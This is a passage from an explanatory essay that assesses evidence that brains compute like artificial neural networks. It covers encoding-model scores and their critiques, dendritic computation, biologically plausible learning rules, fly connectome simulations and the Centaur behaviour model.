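2. Artificial units are similar enough to real neurons to do the same job.
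3. So an engineer could in principle copy a person's connections into a ten-layer network, which would then do the task.

He chose ten layers because his team knew how to train networks of that depth when they did the work he was describing.

Step 2 assumes much of premise 5, so the argument cannot be evidence for that premise. If one real neuron computes as much as many units, as research on its branching dendrites suggests, the network would need more layers. The time limit also matters less for slow thought, because someone who spends five minutes on a puzzle has time for about 60,000 steps of five milliseconds. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a system of rules and symbols can also carry out many operations at once, and that its speed depends on how the brain implements it. The argument therefore rules out a long serial program for quick recognition, but it doesn't show which parallel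 procedure the brain uses.

### Encoding models and noise ceilings

Recordings can say more about the procedure. The usual method is an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a network's activations.

1. Show the same pictures or sentences to the network and to a person or animal, and record the activity of neurons or small regions of the brain.
2. Using most of the material, find the weighted sum of one layer's activations that best fits the responses at each recording site.
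3. Use the same weights to predict the responses to material kept out of the fitting.
4. Measure how well the predictions correlate with the recordings.
5. Divide by the noise ceiling, the highest score any model could reach given how much the recordings vary by chance.

Researchers allow only a weighted sum in step 2 because a more flexible formula could itself perform the computation they credit to the network. Similarly, Sutter and colleagues proved that in tests of whether a network carries out a given procedure, an unrestricted matching can make any network fit.

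Suppose a layer has only two units, A and B, and the best fit for one neuron is 30 × A + 20 × B spikes per second. The researchers then test this fit on four new pictures.

| New picture | A | B | Predicted rate | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 40 | 24 |

The predicted and recorded firing rates have a correlation of 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. But a neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next. If the researchers show the pictures again and the two sets of recordings correlate at 0.64, even a model that predicted the neuron's true average responses perfectly would correlate with one set at only √0.64 = 0.8. Dividing the model's correlation by this maximum gives a corrected score of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Many papers report the square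 of this score, about 56%, as the share of the explainable variance that the model accounts for.

GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 1,600 activations per layer, while one widely used experiment recorded brain activity for only 384 sentences. With more weights than sentences, a weighted sum can fit the training recordings perfectly even if the activations are irrelevant. The score is therefore informative only if the held-out material is independent of the training material.

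### Monkey vision and human language

Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues made the best-known early comparison in 2014. They showed macaques thousands of pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds and recorded from two areas of the visual cortex. V4 is a middle stage of visual processing, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) is a late stage that is important for recognising objects. They had trained their network only to categorise objects. Its top layer accounted for about 49% of the explainable variance in IT, and the layer below it for about 52% in V4. Among the many networks they tried, those that categorised better also tended to predict IT responses better.

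Later work found that the order of the layers often matches the order of the brain areas. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, the earlier half of a network's layers predicted V4 better, and the later half predicted IT better. The best layers reached noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for IT. Having layers is not enough to produce this order. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on different tasks, and in most of them the layer that best matched V4 came after the one that best matched V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But the same layer matched both areas best in an untrained network and in networks trained to find edges or solve jigsaw puzzles.

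In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues extended the method to language. They compared 43 models with three sets of recordings from people's language areas as they read or listened. GPT-2 XL predicted the recordings best, accounting for 100% of the explainable variance in one set. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the recordings better, and even untrained models did surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how people understand language. Their result supports the idea that brains predict more directly than Agüera y Arcas's argument that brains must be predictors because language models succeed.

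### High scores without human vision

The central objection in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) is that good predictions don't show that two systems work alike. A digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, but their mechanisms are entirely different.

Marin Dujmović and colleagues added small patches of pixels to photographs, so that the patch alone gave away the category, and trained a network on them. The network learned to rely on the patches, which a monkey would not do. The researchers then compared the network with recordings from monkey inferior temporal cortex (IT), using a method that measures how differently each system responds to every pair of pictures and correlates the two sets of differences. By choosing where to put the patches, they could raise the score to the level of a network trained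 on ordinary photographs, even though the network still relied on the patches. The patches were artificial, but ordinary photographs contain shortcuts too. For example, a network could identify an elephant by its skin instead of its shape.

Bowers and colleagues therefore prefer controlled experiments, which change one feature of a picture at a time. The networks they reviewed did badly on many of these.

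| Picture | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| A cat's outline filled with elephant skin | Usually answer "cat" | Usually answer "elephant" |
| A camel's silhouette, with either a jagged outline or its parts rearranged | Do better with the jagged outline | Do better with the rearranged parts |
| A figure made of lines, with one line moved from above its neighbour to below | Usually notice the difference | Treat it as the same figure |
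| Two slightly offset lines inside a square, then with more squares added alongside | Find the offset easier to judge with more squares | Don't show this improvement |

CORnet-S, a network that some researchers had described as the best model of the visual pathway, relied mostly on texture. It also had one of the highest scores for matching human behaviour on Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. At the time, Brain-Score's data for the inferior temporal cortex (IT) came from only three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) add in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that when researchers manipulated the pictures, the backgrounds rather than the objects drove most of Brain-Score's predictions. They make a similar criticism of Centaur, a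 language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments.

In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) defend the comparisons and object that their critics dispute the leading models without offering alternatives. They want shared public benchmarks to which anyone can add new tests, and regard studying one effect at a time as unconstructive. But there are alternatives, such as Irving Biederman's theory that people recognise objects by their parts, which explains many findings about shape and which researchers later built into a network. The network cannot take a photograph as input, so it cannot appear on a ranking like Brain-Score.

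Another answer is that better training can remove the mismatches. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos, 2023) argues that later networks often overcome the limitations of current ones. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision* (Jang, McCormack and Tong, 2021) gives an example. Unlike people, standard networks were unusually bad at recognising objects through random speckle and coped better with smoother, blotchier noise. After training on noisy pictures, the networks predicted how much noise people could tolerate in each image and matched brain activity better.

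Training doesn't always have this effect. Malhotra and colleagues first trained networks to rely on shape, then taught them new objects that they could identify either by shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one segment. The networks switched to the other feature, even when the researchers froze 49 of the 50 layers. People in the same experiment relied on shape.

### Sentence length and word position

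Schrimpf's language result had a different problem. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a moment later, whatever the person is reading. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used in fitting. A model could then do well just by treating nearby sentences as similar.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, compared how well GPT-2 XL and a baseline that contains no language predict brain activity. The baseline gives similar numbers to sentences that are close together in one passage and unrelated numbers to sentences from different passages. On all three sets of recordings, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better. When the researchers held out whole passages, the baseline's score fell to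 zero, because its numbers for those passages were unrelated to its numbers for the rest. GPT-2 XL's score also fell, but stayed above the baseline's.

The main findings of 2021 disappeared in these recordings when whole passages were held out. Language models that were better at predicting the next word no longer predicted brain activity better. GPT-style models, which read only from left to right, did no better than recurrent networks or models that also use later words.

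In an earlier paper, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues investigated what GPT-2 XL was picking up by adding simple features one at a time to a model of brain activity in two reading experiments. The table gives the share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance that these features could also account for.

| Features included | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
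|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| Also a fixed list of numbers for each content word | 81% | 90% |
| Also which sense of the word is meant | 86% | 93% |
| Also the sentence's grammatical structure | 90% | 98% |

Most of the match therefore came from features that involve little or no understanding of words in context. GPT-2 XL alone explained only 3% to 4% of the variance in these recordings before noise correction, so there was little explained variance to divide among the features.

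The same approach explained why untrained networks had done well. Sentence length and position accounted for essentially all of the variance that an untrained GPT-2 XL explained. Its activation function turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero, so the activations summed over all the words are larger for longer sentences, even if all the weights are random. Word counting is a much simpler explanation for the success of untrained networks than a brain-like transformer design, which some researchers had inferred from it.

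Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three sets of recordings, which come from ten, five and five people. They also point out that a feature that tracks position may stand in for real language processing, because in one set activity rises from word to word as people work out what a sentence means.

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase accepted the corrections when he reviewed the work in *Open reviews* (2025), but warned against applying them to the whole field. Most of the other studies he checked had already held out continuous stretches of text or whole stories for testing. He considered the three sets of recordings small and odd, since two of them used isolated sentences or short passages. A study with brain scans of 100 people and magnetic recordings from 95 had found that models that predict words better also predict brain activity better. Hadidi and colleagues agree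 that the evidence from other studies is mixed but leans toward that conclusion.

### Whether better models still predict brains better

For language, larger models still tend to score higher. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) found that scores rose with a model's size and with the amount of preceding text it received. The paper also measured timing, which is how closely the order of a model's layers follows the order in which the brain activity matching each layer appears after a word. Timing also improved with size and context, and models with better timing tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.54).

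Predicting words may not be what makes models brain-like. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) examined the layers of language models in Chinese, English and French. In all three languages, the middle layers predicted brain activity best, but the final layer was best at predicting words. How strongly each layer compressed its information didn't explain the pattern either. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, suggest instead that learning to predict words is one way to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes. A brain could then have similar features without predicting words.

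*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) reports that as vision networks become larger and more accurate, they increasingly rely on strategies unlike those of humans. It recommends different training data and learning methods rather than more scale.

Very different networks also get similar scores, which makes the scores hard to interpret. Bowers and colleagues cite work in which vision networks with very different designs predicted the brain about equally well. Another group found that a network's score depends on how many independent ways its activations vary, even after controlling for its design and training. A weighted sum of more varied activations can fit more patterns of brain activity. Another possible explanation is that all these networks have learned the same brain-like features. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*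 tested whether such comparisons can distinguish between models, using 4.5 million human judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. The researchers fitted 20 vision models to these judgements, used one model at a time to generate artificial answers, and then fitted all 20 to those answers. The model that best fitted the answers was not always the one that had produced them, so a high score does not reliably identify the right model, even when one of the candidates is known to be right.

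Höfling et al. (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, found that vision models with nearly the same score on one brain region differed sharply on a stricter test that compared patterns of similarity across many regions.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set four such tests for language models:

- The model must predict brain activity better than simple features do, and better than sham versions of itself, such as its own activations shifted in time.
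- Its pattern of matches across the brain must resemble the pattern that another brain recording produces.
- Removing a particular kind of information from the model must damage the predictions that should depend on it.
- Its scores must come reasonably close to the agreement between brain recordings.

None of the 146 comparisons in the final analysis passed. In an earlier stage, 196 of 414 scores beat the simple features, but none also beat the best sham. Artificial data with a known signal passed all four tests, so the tests can give positive results. In one set of recordings, brain activity from one session also passed the pattern test when compared with another session. In a second set, even one person's brain activity failed that test when compared with another person's, so little can be concluded from a language model's failure there. Jia limits the conclusion to these recordings and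 models.

### What a controlled comparison would need

Critics and defenders agree that researchers should hold out whole stories, or preferably whole sets of words, and check that a network improves predictions beyond what position, word rate and other simple features provide. Nastase also recommends testing whether a model fitted to one person's brain activity predicts another's.

A harder test is to change something and see whether the network and the brain respond in the same way. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning* (Millière, 2024) lists ways to do this when comparing behaviour, and they would also suit brain recordings. Experimenters can use material that was not in the network's training data, pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, and networks whose training data they control. Pictures like the cat with elephant skin are well suited to this, because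 a system that relies on shape should respond to them differently from one that relies on texture.

Researchers can also change the network. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that the story passages where language models predict brain activity badly are mainly about social and emotional matters or physical common sense. Training GPT-2 XL further on these subjects improved the match. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, suggests using networks as biologists use laboratory animals, altering them to test ideas. One technique is to train a language model further on brain recordings.

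It helps to know which procedures could solve the task. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) illustrates this with a version of exclusive-or in which a third input also indicates the answer, by a large or a small margin. If the margin is large, a network with one hidden layer learns to use the third input. If the margin is small, it learns a separate unit for each of the four cases. The same network solves almost the same task by two procedures, and its individual units show which one it is using.

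This kind of comparison has worked best on the task of keeping track of direction and position while moving. Networks trained to do this by adding up movements have developed the same mechanism that neuroscientists have found in the brains of flies and mammals. Whittington and Dorrell argue that a few biological constraints explain much of the resemblance, including that firing rates cannot fall below zero and that activity uses energy. Under these constraints, two neurons that must together represent two independent quantities can use the least energy when each represents one, and neurons in these brain areas are often specialised in this way.

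They describe their thesis as a long way from substantiated. Scientists don't know what procedure the brain uses for vision, and often don't know exactly what task it is solving. The position-tracking result is good evidence that a trained network can find a brain's procedure, but tracking position is a simple, well-defined task that flies can also do. Nobody has yet made a comparison this precise for human reasoning.

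## Real neurons, real wiring and simulated nervous systems

Biologists can test premise 5 by studying the brain's parts and connections instead of comparing activity patterns. If the brain's intelligence comes from network computation, neurons should function roughly like a neural network's units, brains should have some workable way to adjust their connections, and a simulated network with an animal's real wiring should behave somewhat like the animal.

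### How much one neuron computes

Real neurons are more complicated than the units of an artificial neural network. A pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, receives thousands of inputs on branches called dendrites, and the effect of each input depends on nearby activity on the same branch. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured this difference in complexity by finding how large a network must be to imitate one such neuron.

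*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021) uses neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a neuron from a rat's cortex. The researchers gave the model random patterns of incoming spikes, recorded its output, and trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, whether it would fire. A single hidden unit was enough to imitate a much simpler model neuron that only adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold. The cortical model needed a network with five to eight layers. An earlier version of the paper gave the figure as seven.

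Most of the difficulty comes from one kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor, which passes much more current when the membrane around it is already at a higher voltage. A synapse therefore has a larger effect when its neighbours are active too. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer could imitate it.

The number of layers also depends on the kind of network that does the imitating. The seven-layer network has 9.2 million weights, and *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that four layers do almost as well. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) matched the same kind of cortical model with only a few thousand adjustable parameters by building in features of real neurons. The figure of five to eight layers therefore describes how deep a network of ordinary units needs to be for this task, and is a poor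 measure of the neuron's own complexity.

Human neurons may produce a kind of dendritic spike that the rat model doesn't. Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded from human cortical tissue and found spikes in the dendrites that are largest when the input is just strong enough to trigger them and shrink as the input gets stronger. In the formula that Li, Sun and Zang (2026) use for these spikes in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, a spike that starts 10 millivolts above the threshold has 43% of its full size, and one that starts 20 millivolts above has 18%.

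A dendrite like this can compute exclusive-or, which no single threshold unit can. Either of two inputs alone produces a large spike, while both together overshoot the threshold and produce a small one. Gidon and colleagues showed this in a computer model based on their recordings, according to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*. The result is therefore better evidence of what such a cell could do than of what it does while someone is thinking. In simulations by Li and colleagues, the effect persisted when they moved the synapses but collapsed when all the inputs arrived at the same instant.

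These findings refute the idea that one neuron is equivalent to one unit. They weaken premise 5 less, because a network whose parts are small networks is still a network of units, though a larger one. Imitating each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 8 × 10^17 weights in total at 9.2 million weights per neuron, or about 2.6 × 10^14 at 3,000 per neuron. The lower total is less than three times the number of synapses in the brain. Both totals are probably too high, since most of the brain's neurons are small cells with few inputs.

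The equivalent network is also deeper. If recognising an animal in a photograph takes about fifteen stages of neurons, and each neuron is equivalent to seven layers, the network has about 100 layers. Sutskever argued that ten layers can do whatever a person does in a fraction of a second. On these numbers ten layers are too few, but his argument still works with a deeper network.

### Signals that bypass the connections

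Evidence that thinking depends on influences unlike weighted connections would be a more serious problem for premise 5. Brains have several candidates. Neuromodulators are chemicals that spread through whole regions and change how neurons respond for seconds or minutes. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, also affect the activity of neurons. Active neurons also produce weak electric fields, which can slightly shift the voltage of nearby neurons even when no synapse connects them.

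Some critics think such differences settle the matter. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, the science historian Matthew Cobb calls McCulloch and Pitts's framework "complete rubbish" as an account of nervous systems. One of his examples is a maggot neuron that signals how far the body has stretched. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires faster the more the maggot stretches, whereas a McCulloch–Pitts neuron either fires or doesn't.

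That example counts against the 1943 neuron more than against later units, which have graded activations. Neuromodulators are a better objection, because an ordinary network's weights stay the same while it runs. But an engineer could represent a neuromodulator with a unit that connects to every neuron in a region and multiplies the strength of their inputs. Transformers already do something comparable, because attention sets connection strengths that change with the text.

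The principle would be hard to defend if reasoning depended on quantities that vary continuously through the tissue, such as the exact shape of an electric field, in such fine detail that no manageable list of numbers could replace them. Nobody has shown that it does, and the noisiness of neurons is some reason to doubt it.

Premise 5 could also fail in a less dramatic way. If chemicals and glia carry out much of the brain's computation, a simulation that included them all might reason as a brain does, but "a network of simple units" would be a poor description of it. Premise 5 would then hold only in the loose sense that a computer can model almost anything.

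### Whether brains could learn by backpropagation

The connections that produce intelligence must form somehow, but backpropagation as engineers use it looks impossible in a brain. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) reviews the reasons.

The best-known difficulty with backpropagation in the brain is called the weight transport problem. In the three-unit chain that illustrated backpropagation earlier, the hidden unit's share of the error was the output error multiplied by the second weight. A computer can read that weight from memory, but a synapse generally carries signals one way. To send the error back, a brain would need another connection, and the two would have to stay equally strong as learning changed them.

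The hidden neuron would also have to keep its share of the error separate from its ordinary activity, because that activity carries information about the task to the neurons it connects to. Finally, backpropagation alternates between using the network and correcting it, whereas animals learn while they act.

Researchers have proposed several substitutes, including feedback alignment, in which the return connections have fixed random strengths. Suppose the same chain again starts with weights of 0.5 and 1 and a target of 1, but its return connection has a strength of −0.4, so even the sign is wrong.

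1. The output starts at 0.5 and gets worse. After seven rounds it is −0.70.
2. Meanwhile the wrong feedback has made the first weight negative. The hidden activation is now negative as well, so the ordinary rule for the second weight pushes that weight down.
3. In the ninth round the second weight also becomes negative. It now agrees in sign with the return connection, and the feedback is pointing the right way.
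4. After ten rounds the output is 1.03.

In feedback alignment, the forward weights adapt to the feedback connections, so nothing has to copy the forward weights. It works surprisingly well on various tasks, according to Etter. Sign symmetry requires only that each feedback connection have the same sign as its forward connection, excitatory or inhibitory, and in some cases it comes close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet.

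In target propagation, return connections send each layer the activations it should have had, and the layer adjusts its own weights to come closer to them. Early versions worked poorly because the return connections reconstructed a layer's input from its output imperfectly. Later versions correct for this error and work much better.

Other proposals concern where the brain might keep the errors. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, model a cortex in which some neurons represent the input and others represent errors. Alternatively, one neuron could do both, with the error in its far dendrites and its ordinary activity in the cell body. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* explains that rearranging the terms in the equations of a model with separate error units gives the equations of a dendritic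 model. The two could therefore learn in much the same way despite their different anatomy.

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, looked in mice for teaching signals specific to individual neurons. They connected a few of each mouse's neurons to a computer and rewarded the mouse for controlling the activity of two groups of four or five cells. Because they had chosen the cells and the reward rule, they knew what each cell contributed to success. The two groups were mixed in the same patch of cortex, so a chemical spreading through the tissue would reach both alike. The researchers reported finding neuron-specific teaching signals in the dendrites.

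This is good evidence that the cortex has one thing backpropagation needs, signals tailored to each neuron. It doesn't show that the cortex uses backpropagation, because target propagation and some forms of reinforcement learning use such signals too. An experiment on a handful of neurons also can't show how an error might travel back through many stages.

*Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* points out that an animal that gets better at a task must, by definition, have changed its brain in a direction that reduces its errors. Brains can therefore find useful changes, but how they do so is an open question. Premise 4 doesn't depend on the answer, since engineers can use any learning rule they like. A strong version of premise 5 adds that brains learn the way artificial networks do. Evidence from mice gives this version some support but doesn't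 come close to proving it.

### From a wiring map to a simulation

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers slice a brain very thinly, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from slice to slice. The map is static, so simulating the brain also requires a model of what each neuron does.

The usual choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Incoming spikes push its voltage up or down, and between spikes the voltage leaks back towards its resting value. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used these equations for every neuron in the central brain of a fruit fly:

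dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest))/T

dg/dt = −g/τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input still acting on it. T (20 milliseconds) sets how quickly the voltage responds, and τ (5 milliseconds) sets how quickly an input fades. When an upstream neuron fires, g jumps up by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells if the upstream neuron is excitatory, and down by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The threshold is −45 millivolts.

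Suppose one neuron makes 100 excitatory synapses onto another. A single spike raises g by 27.5 millivolts, but g decays before the voltage can rise that far. The voltage peaks at −47.7 millivolts about nine milliseconds later, then falls back toward rest. If a second spike arrives five milliseconds after the first, their effects add up and the receiving neuron fires. It doesn't fire if the second spike arrives 50 milliseconds later, because most of the first spike's effect has gone.

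### A simulated fly tastes sugar

Shiu and colleagues simulated 127,400 neurons, giving them all the same resting voltage, threshold and time constants, with values from earlier research on flies. They took the number of synapses between neurons from the connectome and used a separate prediction of each neuron's chemical transmitter to classify it as excitatory or inhibitory. The only number they fitted themselves was the voltage change per synapse, 0.275 millivolts, which they chose so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons drove MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, at about 80% of its maximum rate.

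The model's response depended largely on its wiring. With the real connectome, activating the sugar neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire in every simulation. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations.

In the largest test, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron one at a time in the simulation. They then used light to activate the same types in living flies and watched for the movement that MN9 produces.

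| Model's prediction | Flies moved | Flies did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 10 | 1 |
| No movement | 4 | 91 |

The model also predicted an unexpected role for a little-understood class of taste neurons, named after the receptor Ir94e. Earlier research had suggested that these neurons help attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the simulation, they inhibited MN9, though not enough to block the response to strong sugar. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions.

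Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions in total, and 91% agreed with the experiments. That figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because most neuron types in the large test don't move the feeding tube. Predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106 types, or 87%, while the model was right for 95%. Without that test, the model's accuracy was 84%, which is still high for a simulation with one fitted number.

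Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron that has no other input has no effect. Real circuits often work by releasing a neuron from constant inhibition, and the researchers suspect this is why the model was wrong about an inhibitory cell type called Phantom. The model was also wrong about Usnea, a cell type that flies need to respond normally to sugar. When the researchers disabled a gene needed to process neuropeptides, a class of chemical messenger, in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. This is direct evidence that chemical signals missing from the wiring map can affect behaviour.

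### A simulated fly sees motion

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion as a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The connectome, a map of the fly's neural wiring, fixed which neurons connect and how many synapses each pair shares. That left 734 unknown numbers, such as the strength of a synapse between two given types. The researchers set these by training the network with backpropagation to detect motion in video clips. They used backpropagation to estimate missing measurements, not as a theory of how flies learn.

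The researchers trained 50 versions of the simulated network without any recordings of neural activity, then compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Fly neurons tend to prefer either brightening or dimming, and the ten versions, taken together, correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types where experimenters had established it. They also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 are the cells that respond to the direction of motion. This is a much closer match than one obtained by fitting a weighted sum of activations to brain recordings, because each simulated neuron corresponds to a particular real one.

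Accurate predictions required both the full wiring and training on the task. Versions with the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers predicted the direction of motion badly. Versions trained on the task but built only from which cell types connect predicted activity badly in general.

Training did not always produce the motion preferences found in real flies. In real flies, T4c cells respond to upward motion. In the trained versions, some had T4c cells that preferred upward motion, some had T4c cells that preferred downward motion, and some had T4c cells with no preference. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The versions that preferred upward motion did best, but by so little that a researcher without recordings from real flies would have had weak grounds for choosing them.

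### What the maps leave out

In September 2026, researchers at the Janelia Research Campus and their partners published a connectome of the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly, which has about 166,700 neurons. Unlike the 2024 map of a female's brain, it includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between brain and body much as our spinal cord does. People online soon released videos of virtual flies that played the video games *Beat Saber* and *Doom*, traded cryptocurrency and controlled a robot.

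In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could trace did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly, for example, had trained so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or changed the connectome's own weights. Mineault writes that in those projects "the connectome is beside the point".

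He also notes that the maps give the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how much current each synapse passes, how long a signal takes to arrive, or how each neuron responds electrically. Shiu and colleagues add that their electron microscope data don't show gap junctions, through which current flows directly between cells. A connectome therefore narrows down the possible simulations but doesn't determine a single one.

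Flies are also an easy case because their wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and determines much of what their circuits do. Learning determines more of what circuits do in the mammalian cortex. A map of one person's cortex would need accurate connection strengths to capture what that person had learned, and synapse counts alone might not provide them.

Better simulations of the body can fill some of the gaps. Xu Yue (2026) reported in China Science Daily on a model that Janelia researchers presented in November. The researchers connected each of a simulated fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that control it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to their sensory neurons. When they prompted the fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons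 while the fly walked forwards made it turn.

### The digital sphinx

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain, and released a video of it controlling a simulated body. But the company describes the activity it feeds into the visual neurons as somewhat "decorative", because it doesn't yet have much influence on what the fly does.

Two weeks later, a group at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd model, as The Transmitter recounts in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated fly the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The worm has no legs and only 302 neurons, and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than that.

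1. They simulated the worm's connectome and left its connections as they were.
2. They wired 148 sensors on the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random.
3. They added an artificial network that turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 motors in the fly's joints.
4. They trained only this added network, by reinforcement learning, to copy the leg movements of real flies.

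The simulated fly walked realistically, with coordinated legs. All the learning had happened in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues argued that a randomly connected network could have worked as well as the worm's. They concluded that realistic movement is no evidence that a model's brain works like the animal's, and that a model with an accurate brain and an accurate body can still be meaningless if the links between them are wrong.

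The journal *eLife* published reviews of *The digital sphinx* in August. The reviewers accepted the paper's warning but found the experiment incomplete. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so their wiring might supply a useful rhythm for walking but do worse at a task such as navigating by sight. One reviewer asked how anyone could have discovered that the model was meaningless without already knowing that the brain came from a worm.

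Shuffling the connections in a simulated nervous system is one way to test whether its behavior depends on the real wiring. When Shiu and colleagues did this, their simulated fly almost always stopped responding to sugar, so its response depended on the real connections. Reviewers suggested the same test for the sphinx. If the sphinx walks just as well with a shuffled worm connectome, its walking doesn't depend on the worm's particular wiring.

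## Whether predicting behaviour explains it

Premise 6 is that showing how a computation produces intelligence counts as explaining it. Whether this is true depends on what an explanation of a mental capacity must contain.

### Laws, breakdowns and mechanisms

Some explanations derive behaviour from a law. According to Hick's law, the time people take to choose rises by the same amount each time the number of equally likely options doubles. If someone takes 0.35 seconds to choose between two options and 0.5 seconds to choose among four, the law predicts 0.65 seconds for eight. But the law doesn't show why choosing takes longer when there are more options. The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 2000 that most psychological laws are effects that themselves need explaining.

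Cummins preferred to explain a capacity by breaking it down into simpler operations. Suppose people choose by repeatedly ruling out half of the remaining options. Each doubling of the number of options then adds one step, and Hick's law follows. This explains the law if people choose that way, but other procedures could produce the same reaction times.

In a mechanistic explanation, each operation also corresponds to a part of the real system, so damaging that part disrupts the operation. Neuroscientists have an explanation of this kind for the brainstem circuit that holds the eyes in position.

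*On Models, Prediction, and Scientific Roles Thereof* (2026) argues that computational models shouldn't have to provide numerical predictions. That seems right for a model meant to show that some procedure could produce a capacity. It is less convincing for a model of the procedure people use, because only predictions can distinguish that procedure from others that could produce the same capacity.

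Multiple realizability supports premise 1 of the argument for network intelligence, because it means that brains aren't the only things that can be intelligent. But the more procedures can produce a capacity, the less we can learn about people from a network that has it. If only one procedure could produce the capacity, any successful network would have to use ours. If ten could, and nothing favoured one over another, the chance that a network used ours would be one in ten. We need evidence beyond success to narrow the list, such as the network making the same errors as people.

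### A model of ten million choices

The language model Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to get such evidence from behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which buttons they pressed and any feedback. They then trained Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 to predict the button presses. They kept its original weights fixed and trained only a set of added weights, 0.15% as many.

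The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored the model by the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the choice each participant made. Lower is better, and random guessing between two options scores 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Existing cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
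| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options with unknown rewards | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

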